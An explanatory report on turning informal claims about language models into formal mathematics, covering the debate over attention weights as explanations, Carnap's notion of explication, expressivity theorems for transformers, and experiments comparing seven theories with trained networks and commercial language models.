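# Turning Informal Claims about Language Models into Mathematics: Where Formal Models of Attention, In-Context Learning and Generalisation Keep or Lose the Meaning

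## From an informal claim to a formal model

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, most of which use the transformer, a neural-network design that a team mostly from Google introduced in 2017.

Researchers say that a language model attends to a word, learns from its prompt, generalises to new problems, or hallucinates a court case. These are informal claims, meaning that nobody has yet defined their terms mathematically. To prove anything about such a claim, theorists must replace it with definitions and a statement precise enough to prove or refute. This replacement is called a formalisation. It can fail even when the proof is correct, because the theorem may use the same words for something other than what people meant.

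Drift is a difference in meaning between an informal claim and the formal statement meant to express it. Some drift is deliberate. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows that this is a simplification, and a theorist who gives a network unlimited numerical precision usually knows it too. Such deliberate simplifications are called idealisations. Problems arise when someone restates the theorem in ordinary language and forgets what the formal version changed.

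### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence is a sequence of 36 characters or seven words. Current practice lies in between, using a vocabulary of tokens, which include common word fragments such as "ing" and "pre" and many whole words. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the standard transformer of 2017, each vector has 512 numbers.

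The output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers $\theta$ inside it, so that real text becomes more probable under the model. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise in essentially this form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{\ell}\log \pi\big(f^{(n)}_\ell \mid f^{(n)}_1,\dots,f^{(n)}_{\ell-1};\theta\big)$$

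Here $f^{(n)}_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$ in the $n$-th training text, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. The lower this probability, the larger the sum. Engineers often call the parameters "weights", but they are different from attention weights, which the model computes afresh for every input.

Between input and output sits a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network processes each position by itself. For attention, the model multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query $q$. It multiplies the vector at every available position $t$ by two other learned matrices to get a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Queries and keys only set the proportions; the values are what the model mixes. The rule, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017),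 in *Attention Is All You Need*, reads for a single query

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_t \alpha_t v_t .$$

The product $q\cdot k_t$ is a single number that is larger when the two vectors line up better. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from becoming huge when $d$ is large. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Two tokens with scores of 2.2 and 0 get attention weights of about 0.9 and 0.1.

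When a model generates text, a position must not draw on later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. All the other weights are positive in exact arithmetic, though theorists often simplify by assuming that the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. Each layer runs several of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Their standard 2017 model had eight heads per layer, and each head used value vectors of 64 numbers.

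### From "attends to" to "important"

Phuong and Hutter describe the query–key products as the degree to which a context token is important for the prediction. This description is not part of the formula, and the algorithm would return the same numbers without it. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and pointed to heads whose behaviour seemed related to the syntax of the sentence.

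Suppose two tokens have the same value vector $v$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head returns $0.9v + 0.1v = v$, and with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 it also returns $v$. A heatmap of the weights would highlight a different word in each case, but the rest of the network would receive the same output from the head. Identical value vectors occur in real models. Baptista and colleagues describe a way of encoding position that alters only the query–key product, not the values. Meta's LLaMA-3.2 models use this encoding, so in their first layer any two occurrences of the same token have identical value vectors.

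Attention weights can also misrepresent how much each value vector contributes to the sum when the vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one added by a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

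The new measure fixes the comparison between long and short vectors, but not the one between equal vectors. It still rates one of the two equal tokens nine times as high as the other, although swapping their weights changes nothing. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which everyday sense of "important" was meant. If it meant how much a token contributes to the output, the measure is right, because nine tenths of the sum came from one token. If it meant how much the output would change if things had been different, both tokens score zero on the swap.

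### Carnap's account of making a concept exact

Philosophers worked on this problem long before there were language models. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an unclear concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he wanted examples to be used first to clarify which use of the word was meant. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, concerns "true" as used in "true sentence", not in "true friend".

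Carnap then asked four things of the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

- similarity: it should preserve the intended uses of the old one;
- exactness: it should belong to a sufficiently clear and exact language;
- fruitfulness: it should help in stating laws or link up with established theories;
- simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the rest, the simplest wins.

The two concepts can be similar without covering the same things. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. Similarity and fruitfulness can therefore conflict, and Carnap allowed large departures from ordinary use where the gain justified them. He also did not think that a concept has only one correct explicatum, since the choice depends on the purpose.

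As an explicatum of importance, the attention weight is exact, and it is simple because the model already computes it. Its weak point is similarity, and Carnap's work on confirmation suggests why. When scientists say that evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$, they may mean that $H$ is probable given $E$, so that $P(H\mid E)$ exceeds some threshold, or that $E$ has raised the probability of $H$, so that $P(H\mid E) > P(H)$. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions hold for high probability and others for raised probability, and that the absurd result follows only if both kinds are combined. Measuring contribution and then drawing a conclusion about dependence confuses two senses of importance in the same way.

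Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that the old problem was often a product of vague wording and should be dropped. His reply seems weaker for claims about machines, because someone who wants to know why a network flagged a patient's discharge summary will still want to know after a theorist has proved something about a more precisely defined quantity.

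### The steps, and where the meaning can shift

To prove anything about the claim that attention weights show which words drove a model's output, a theorist must first choose a mathematical definition of the model. In 2022, five years after the transformer was invented, Phuong and Hutter could find no published pseudocode for any version of it, and wrote some that fits in about 50 lines. Theorists still define the transformer in different ways. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) defines one whose numerical precision may grow with the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Engineers fix a real network's precision in advance, so a theorem can end up describing a different object from the network people use.

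A notation error can have the same effect. Baptista and colleagues clearly mean to exclude later tokens, but they multiply those tokens' scores by zero. Because $\exp(0)=1$, the formula as written still gives every later token a positive weight in the average. Setting the scores to minus infinity, as in the original paper, would exclude them.

The next step is to specify the tasks or the data. Theorems about training usually assume, as Baptista and colleagues do, that the training texts are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They note that practice violates this assumption, because companies filter the collection, remove duplicates and rebalance it based on how the whole collection performs. If someone cites a result about ideal data or an artificial task as a claim about ordinary text, the result has drifted to *other tasks*.

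The quantifier is easier to overlook. "A transformer can do this" may mean that some setting of the parameters does it (expressivity) or that training on finite data finds such a setting (learnability). Neither implies that every setting does it. Even $\theta^*$, the standard symbol for the best parameters, may differ from what training finds. Baptista and colleagues define it as the minimiser of the training objective and note that practitioners usually reach it only approximately. Proving that a suitable setting exists and then claiming that training finds one is drift to *another quantifier*.

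The last choice is the measure, the number that stands in for the informal word. For "drove the output", candidates include the attention weight, the length of the weighted vector, the gradient (how fast the output changes with small changes in the input) and the change in output after deleting the word. These measures can disagree, so treating evidence about one as evidence about another is drift to *another measure*. Finally, a definition may be *too broad or too narrow*, including things nobody would call by that name or excluding clear cases.

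The next step is the proof, and one about attention weights is short enough to give in full. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, build on a 2020 result by Brunner and colleagues. If a head's value vectors have $d_v$ entries and the head attends to more than $d_v+1$ tokens, then infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output from that head. Suppose we change each weight $\alpha_t$ by a small amount $\delta_t$. The output stays the same if $\sum_t \delta_t v_t = 0$, which is $d_v$ equations, and the weights still sum to one if $\sum_t \delta_t = 0$, which is one more. There are more unknowns than equations, so a solution other than all zeros exists. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding any small enough multiple of this solution keeps them positive. For a head with 64-entry value vectors, 66 tokens are enough, which is two or three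 sentences of English.

The last step is to translate the theorem back into an informal claim. The theorem describes what would happen if someone overwrote the attention weights by hand. It doesn't establish whether the network's own queries and keys could produce the alternative weights, so it doesn't show that attention weights cannot explain what a model does. That claim also depends on what counts as an explanation. For a long text, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the output. Counting every such set as an explanation is too broad, but requiring a unique set would leave the text with no explanation at all. That seems too narrow for a film review in which any one of three damning sentences would have settled the verdict.

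### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had this argument in 2019, using experiments rather than theorems. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention step on top. They tested these models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

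They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the agreement between weights and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews. In a task of sorting hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low agreement. Its state at any word may already carry information from all the others, so a weight at "waste" is not a weight on "waste" alone. A transformer has the same property above its first layer.

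They also reasoned that different attention weights should produce a different prediction. They shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, and then searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times, on a scale where 1 is positive. But when a network had recognised diabetes in a hospital discharge summary, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because the decision depended on a few telltale words.

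Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and found a new substitute for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give about the same output. The search showed that for many texts, taken one at a time, some deceptive weighting exists. An argument against the network's explanations would require one trained network that gives deceptive weightings on all texts.

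They ran four tests on the same kind of LSTM. Fixing all attention weights to be equal barely lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. They then used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task this network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the LSTM's, so the weights carried information about the words.

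In the fourth test, the one the argument called for, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the effect was smaller than the text-by-text search had suggested. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, level with the original, while its weights were an average distance of 0.405 from the original's, where the maximum is about 0.69. However, the simple network scored only 0.700 when guided by these weights, compared with 0.905 when guided by the original's.

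So the two papers agreed on more than their titles suggest, but they defined explanation differently. If an explanation only has to be plausible, meaning that a person would accept it as a reason, then a rival explanation doesn't count against it, and the proper test is to ask people, which neither team did. If an explanation has to be faithful, it must identify what actually led the network to its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that, under this definition, the existence of rivals should make researchers cautious. Jain and Wallace had allowed that several explanations might hold at once.

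Neither team tested a transformer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies the question in GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-3.2, which generate text. The experiments test whether behaviour depends on attention by shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Choosing which attention weights to use is also difficult in models of this size, since the version of GPT-2 tested has 144 sets of weights, one for each of the 12 heads in its 12 layers.

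In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived formulas for two ways of explaining a one-layer attention classifier's predictions: the gradient and LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both formulas depend on the network's final layer, whereas the attention weights do not. If that layer maps a token's value vector to zero, the token adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. These are solid reasons to prefer the gradient or LIME for explaining a prediction, at least in this model. It lacks the additional layers and non-linear steps of a real transformer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over directly.

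Naim and Asher tried to defend attention weights against the theorem that infinitely many alternative weightings can give the same output. From all the weightings that sum to one and give that output, they pick one by a geometrical projection and call it efficient attention. Because it is unique, it avoids the charge of arbitrariness. People could read its entries as shares if they were never negative, but Naim and Asher's proof of this is wrong. A counterexample has three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, with attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so that the output is 0.03. The projection gives roughly 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These sum to one and return 0.03, but the last token now has a negative share. Naim and Asher had rejected the earlier repair by Brunner and colleagues partly because it could produce negative weights.

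## What a transformer can compute: attention as selection, averaging or a circuit

The dispute over attention as explanation was about what counts as an explanation. A claim like "transformers cannot do X" looks easier to make precise, because X can be a yes-or-no question with a known answer. A typical example, from Lin and Barcelo's *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), is deciding whether a given token occurs an even or odd number of times in a text.

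To prove such claims, theorists treat the transformer as a recogniser. It reads a string of symbols and ends with a single number, and a positive number means yes. It can do a task if some setting of its parameters gives the right answer on every string of every length. (For one fixed length, a large enough network could store a table of all the answers, which would make the question trivial.)

This definition differs from the everyday claim in two ways. Under it, a transformer that fails only on strings of a trillion symbols cannot do the task, although nobody would ever notice the failure. The definition also concerns expressivity, so a transformer may count as able to do a task that training would never teach it.

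### Selecting one position or averaging them all

The exponentials in softmax attention make proofs awkward, so theorists often study simpler rules:

- Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, it takes the leftmost of them or, in some papers, the rightmost.
- Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among all the positions that tie for the highest score.
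- Uniform attention gives every available position the same weight, whatever it contains. A softmax head does this when all its scores are equal.

The choice matters for the majority task, which asks whether at least half the bits in a string are 1. Take the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A uniform head that uses the bits themselves as values returns

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(1+0+1+1+0)=0.6,$$

and the small network after it only has to check that this is at least 0.5. One head in one layer settles the question.

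A unique-hard head returns one of the five bits. Suppose it scores ones above zeros and breaks ties by taking the leftmost. It then returns 1, which is the right answer here, but it also returns 1 for the string 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where the right answer is 0. More heads and layers help with short strings, but no fixed number of them works for all lengths.

Lin and Barcelo's sketch of a more general proof shows why. Before the first layer, the number of different vectors that can occur in a string of length $n$ is proportional to $n$, because each depends only on a symbol and its position. After a unique-hard layer, a position's new vector depends on only two old ones, its own and the one it selected. There are therefore at most about $n^2$ possible vectors after one layer, $n^4$ after two, and so on. With a fixed number of layers the total stays polynomial in $n$, and a circuit of fixed depth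 can look up everything the transformer does. In the early 1980s, Furst, Saxe and Sipser and, separately, Ajtai proved results which imply that circuits of this kind cannot compute majority. The argument does not apply to an averaging head, because its output depends on all $n$ vectors at once.

"Transformers cannot compute majority" and "one attention layer is enough for majority" are therefore both theorems, about different kinds of attention.

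### How much one bit moves the average

If a one in the example becomes a zero, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4. In a string of $n$ bits, the same change moves the average by only $1/n$. With 1,001 bits, 501 ones give an average of about 0.5005, and 500 ones give about 0.4995. Telling all the possible averages apart takes about $\log_2 n$ bits of precision, so a network that averages bits in this way needs more precise numbers as the strings get longer.

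Lin and Barcelo list four assumptions about numerical precision: the number of bits is fixed, as in real networks; it grows logarithmically with the input length; it grows polynomially with the input length; or the arithmetic is exact. They assume exact arithmetic for simplicity, but note that their results also hold with polynomial precision and often with logarithmic precision.

Fixed precision causes a second problem. Uniform weights equal $1/n$, and once $1/n$ is smaller than the smallest positive number the machine can store, every weight becomes zero. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, call the largest possible number of non-zero weights the maximum attention span. If the smallest positive number were 0.01, the span would be 100 positions. In the common 32-bit format the smallest positive number is below $10^{-37}$, so no real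 text comes near the limit, but it still matters for theorems about all lengths.

Li and Cotterell worked out exactly what softmax attention can do under this restriction. Their transformer has fixed precision and no positional encoding (numbers that mark each token's position), and each position attends only to earlier ones. They compare it with finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and store only their current state, which is one of a fixed number. The transformer can recognise exactly the sets of strings that an automaton can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. It can recognise the strings that begin with b, since the automaton need not change state after the first symbol, but not those that end in b, since the automaton would have to switch back and forth between states as it reads.

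Unique-hard attention with ties broken to the right can recognise "ends in b" because the final position attends to the most recent symbol. At fixed precision, this kind of attention can compute everything softmax attention can, and it can also check the last symbol, which softmax attention cannot. Neither can compute majority at fixed precision. When precision may grow, softmax attention can compute majority but unique-hard attention still cannot, so the ranking of the two depends on the precision.

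Even the tie-breaking rule affects what an attention head can compute. A head that always takes the leftmost candidate cannot reliably read the symbol just before the current one, because at every position in the string the preceding symbol would have to be the only candidate. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that unique-hard attention with ties broken to the left is exactly as powerful as softmax attention at fixed precision.

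They suggest that this could explain why transformers struggled, in a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, with strings in which the symbol after a "read" instruction must repeat the symbol after the most recent "write". Finding the most recent "write" is the kind of step that leftmost attention cannot do. But the explanation is tentative, because their theorem covers transformers without positional encodings, and most real ones have them.

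### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Theorists usually measure a transformer against a simpler kind of machine. An upper bound shows that the machine can do everything the transformer can, so the transformer cannot do any task that the machine cannot. A lower bound shows that some transformer can do everything the machine can. Confusing the two leads to wrong claims, because an upper bound never shows that a transformer can do a task, and a lower bound never shows that it cannot. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) sets out seven theories and the known results about each.

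The star-free languages are the sets of strings that can be defined by rules about the order of symbols, without periodic counting. For example, "every a comes before every b" defines a star-free language, while "the number of b's is even" requires periodic counting. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that transformers with unique-hard attention recognise exactly the star-free languages if they have no positional encoding, attend only to earlier positions and break ties by choosing the rightmost position. The transformer may need to be exponentially larger than the rule it implements.

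AC⁰ is a class of tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Each input length has its own circuit, and a gate can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the depth (the longest chain of gates) must stay constant. These are the circuits used in the majority argument. Every task that a transformer with unique-hard attention can solve is in AC⁰, but AC⁰ also contains tasks that these transformers cannot solve, such as distinguishing strings with at least two thirds ones from strings with at most one third.

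TC⁰ adds threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some limit. A single threshold gate can compute majority. TC⁰ is an upper bound on softmax attention with logarithmic precision. Researchers conjecture that this bound is also loose.

C-RASP is a small programming language that can move information between positions only by counting. A C-RASP program for majority counts the ones and zeros so far and outputs yes if there are at least as many ones as zeros. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the counts are 3 and 2, so the program outputs yes. Every C-RASP program translates into a softmax transformer whose heads attend uniformly, so C-RASP gives a lower bound on what softmax transformers can compute.

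This seems to contradict Li and Cotterell, whose softmax transformer cannot compute majority, but the results differ because of a single rounding step. The original translation uses infinite precision, and a 2025 version rounds every number except the sums inside attention, so it can still count over inputs of any length. Li and Cotterell round the attention weights themselves, so when the input is longer than the attention span, the weights round to zero and the transformer can no longer count.

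In the other direction, a C-RASP program can imitate any fixed-precision softmax transformer without positional encodings, so the two are equally powerful if size is ignored. But the program may be exponentially larger, and Altabaa and colleagues proved that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their task is to look up one of $2^m$ items by its $m$-bit key. A single softmax head can do this with vectors of $m+2$ numbers, whereas a C-RASP program needs a number of counting steps at least proportional to $2^m/m$. For $m=20$, the head uses vectors of 22 numbers, and the program needs at least about 52,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

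Two further theories concern communication. In one, massively parallel computation (MPC), many machines split the input, and each is too small to hold all of it. They exchange messages in rounds. A round corresponds roughly to an attention layer, and a task counts as easy if the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input. Theorems show that transformers can simulate these machines and that the machines can simulate transformers. But the theorems allow each machine unlimited computation between rounds, and the simulating transformer has to get wider as the input grows.

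The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts a string in two and limits the information passed from the first part to the second to a summary of $a$ bits and at most $b$ individual tokens. A task is easy if constant values of $a$ and $b$ are enough wherever the cut falls. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, is easy because one bit can summarise the first part. Majority is hard because the summary would need a count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for a string of length $n$. BAPO was proposed as a model of transformers' limited bandwidth, but no theorem connects it to transformers.

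The seventh theory, Sensitivity, is the only one about learnability. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. In 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, flipping any of the three ones changes the majority, but flipping a zero doesn't, so the sensitivity is 3. For parity it is 5, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Averaged over all strings, sensitivity is $n$ for parity and grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for majority. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that when average sensitivity is high, the parameter settings that solve the task are isolated, so small changes to them ruin the solution. Training is then unlikely to settle on one. The theory classes a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, and it applies only to functions of bits.

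### Seven theories against trained networks

Altabaa and colleagues worked out what each theory predicts for 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had gaps. They then ran three experiments.

In the first, they trained small four-layer transformers, each on inputs of a single size $n$ from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. They used up to 65,536 training examples and five random starting points. They counted a task as easy if at least one run at $n=256$ scored at least 90% on a scale where 0 is the score of the best constant answer.

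The second experiment tested length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than any in training. Networks were trained on input sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, in 27 configurations that combined three network sizes with nine positional encodings. Success required a single trained network to pass at every input size up to 256.

In the third, they gave the tasks to five language models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the newest from March 2026. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. They switched reasoning off because the seven theories cover only a single pass through the network. A task counted as easy if any model passed at $n=128$.

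| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | Small, same length | Small, longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | none | easy | easy | easy |
| Majority | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | easy | easy | hard |
| Parity | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, Sensitivity | hard | hard | hard |
| Index: which symbol is at position $i$? | Star-free, C-RASP | easy | – | hard |
| Index, then combine two or three bits (2 tasks) | Star-free, C-RASP | hard | – | hard |
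| Combine two or three bits at fixed, hidden positions (2 tasks) | none | easy | easy | – |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | hard | hard | hard |
| Nested brackets of limited depth (2 tasks) | none | easy | hard | hard |
| Nested brackets of one type, any depth | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | hard | easy | hard |
| Nested brackets of two types, any depth | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, BAPO | hard | hard | hard |
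| One-hop induction | C-RASP | easy | easy | hard |
| Two-hop and three-hop induction (2 tasks) | C-RASP | hard | hard | hard |
| Is this edge in the graph? | Star-free, C-RASP | hard | hard | easy |
| Does a path connect two nodes? (2 tasks) | all six that apply | hard | hard | hard |

The dashes mark results that Altabaa and colleagues did not obtain or did not compare with the theories. In the length experiment, for example, they restricted the index task to the first 20 positions, so it differs from the task the theories cover. Sensitivity applies only to the first nine of the 19 tasks, so its raw counts of agreement (6, 5 and 2) make it look less accurate than it is. The next table gives each theory's correct predictions out of those it made. The last row is a comparison added for this report.

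| Theory | Small, same length | Small, longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

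C-RASP does best among the theories that cover all the tasks. For language models, however, predicting that every task is hard would have scored higher than any of the seven theories, because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones.

Much of this gap arises because the theorems give only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as easy for TC⁰ whenever TC⁰ circuits can solve it, but this means only that the theorems don't rule the task out for transformers. When a transformer fails at such a task, the result is consistent with the theorems but refutes the informal claim that transformers can do whatever TC⁰ circuits can. That claim was worth testing because people do reason that way.

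Some of the tasks also changed between theory and experiment. For binary addition, the theories consider a checker that is given two numbers and a proposed sum, while the trained networks had to produce the sum. The checking task is easy as measured by sensitivity because the proposed sum is almost always wrong when all the bits are random. For two 8-bit numbers, it is right only once in 512 cases, so a checker that rejected every sum would rarely be wrong.

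### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

Theories built on hard attention were wrong about trained networks on the majority task. Small transformers learned the task and still passed on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training. The task needs averaging, which real attention can do but hard attention leaves out.

The pass mark doesn't fully establish how finely the networks averaged. About 5% of all 256-bit strings are exactly one bit short of a tie, and these are the strings on which the $1/n$ difference matters. A network could get half of them wrong and still pass at that length.

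C-RASP's prediction was wrong in the opposite direction for one-hop induction. In this task the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol that followed it. For the input c, a, d, b, a, the answer is d. Real language models contain attention heads that do this, called induction heads. C-RASP predicts that the task is hard because its heads average uniformly and cannot look anything up by content. But small transformers learned it, and 5 of the 27 configurations also handled the longer inputs. When Altabaa and colleagues forced the heads to attend uniformly, as in C-RASP, performance on many tasks became much worse.

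The C-RASP prediction was correct for two and three hops, where the small transformers mostly failed. But it rested on the same reasoning that had given the wrong prediction for a single hop. Transformers can express solutions for two and three hops, so it is more likely that they failed because training did not find those solutions.

Four theories correctly predicted that transformers would fail at parity, and the reason given by at least three of them seems to be wrong. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all imply that no single transformer of the kind they describe can compute parity at every length. But the small transformers failed on strings of only eight bits. After training on 65,536 examples, they scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on those same examples, where guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so a table of 256 answers would have been enough. The limit in these three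 theories appears only as strings grow without end, so it cannot explain failure at eight bits.

Altabaa and colleagues suspect that Sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, because it concerns training. That seems plausible, though Sensitivity's theorem also describes behaviour as $n$ grows, and here $n$ is only eight. A reader who took the correct prediction as support for the AC⁰ account would misunderstand why networks fail, and so what might improve them.

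The cause of failure is clearer in one of the graph tasks. Small transformers could not learn to tell whether a particular edge was in a list of edges, which matched the predictions based on Star-free and C-RASP. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and, during training, told the network whether each edge was the right one. The same kind of network then passed at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One configuration also worked on longer inputs. So the small transformer could already represent the solution, but it needed better training to learn it.

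Positional encodings, which most of the theories leave out or allow in any form, made a large difference. Fixed sinusoidal encodings worked for the index task and relative encodings for one-hop induction. For brackets of one type with unlimited depth, only networks without positional encoding succeeded. The task was therefore hard in the first experiment, which used a single encoding, and easy in the second, which searched through nine. From the first experiment alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that transformers cannot match brackets.

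### Small transformers and language models

The word "transformer" covers both the small networks in these experiments and the language models people use, but the two behaved differently. Small transformers learned majority and the index task at every size, while the language models handled short inputs but failed as the inputs grew. On the edge task, the pattern was reversed. The architecture is broadly the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as the training data, how text is split into tokens, or the many other tasks a language model learns at once.

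The inputs also differed. In the index task, a small transformer received a special token for each position, whereas a language model read a number such as 57 and had to match it to the 57th position in a list.

When GPT-5 could reason at medium effort before answering, most of the failures disappeared. It solved every task up to the largest size tested except nested brackets, binary addition and one version of the index task that combines three bits. The bracket failures probably reflect the awkward answer format, which required listing every legal next symbol after every bracket. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers ran out of tokens, depending on the format.

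Parity was not among the exceptions, and neither was finding a path through a graph, which was hard according to every applicable theory. These results don't contradict the theorems, which cover only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps makes many passes and can use its earlier output. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that with enough such steps a transformer can carry out any computation. The claim "language models cannot compute parity" leaves out the restriction to a single pass, and without that restriction it is false for GPT-5 at the lengths tested.

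### A theory that matched its experiments

Li and Cotterell reported much closer agreement between theory and training. They chose 12 sets of strings. According to their theorem, a fixed-precision softmax transformer can recognise five of these sets but not the other seven. The five include strings that begin with b and strings that contain an a and later a b. The seven include strings that end in b, strings that contain an a immediately followed by a b, strings of the form ababab, strings with an even number of b's, and strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

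They trained five-layer transformers without positional encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols, for a million steps, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, combining five starting points with three learning rates, and counted it as solved only if some run got every test string right. The transformers solved all five tasks inside the theoretical class but none of the other seven, where the best scores ranged from 52.1%, on the even-number task, to 90.0%. LSTMs, an older kind of network, reached 100% on all 12, so the training data were enough for some network to learn each task.

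Li and Cotterell's theory was right 12 times out of 12, and none of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested came close to a perfect record. This is partly because Li and Cotterell trained the same kind of transformer that their theorem describes. Altabaa and colleagues compared one set of networks with all seven theories, most of which describe something else. Positional encodings had a large effect in those experiments, and Li and Cotterell removed them from both the theorem and the networks.

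Li and Cotterell's theory also accounts for a result that the other theories did not predict. Every applicable theory in the comparison predicted that nested brackets of limited depth would be easy for transformers. Small transformers learned these tasks at a fixed length but failed on longer inputs. Li and Cotterell's theorem implies that the transformers it covers cannot recognise such brackets, because an automaton that tracks the depth has to keep returning to earlier states.

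The stricter pass mark makes little difference to the seven failures. If half the test strings should have been accepted, the best score among them, 90.0%, becomes 80% on the scale that Altabaa and colleagues used, which is still a fail. In one further experiment, though, the choice of mark would have changed the result. In most real transformers a position can also attend to itself, which Li and Cotterell's main theorem does not allow. They proved that such a transformer cannot recognise strings that begin with bb. While the input so far contains only b's, each head averages identical vectors and returns the same vector, so the transformer cannot distinguish the first b from the second. The best such network they trained reached 95.8%, while a network whose positions could attend only to earlier ones reached 100%. By the same conversion, 95.8% becomes about 92%, which would count as a pass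 even though they had proved that such a transformer cannot do the task.

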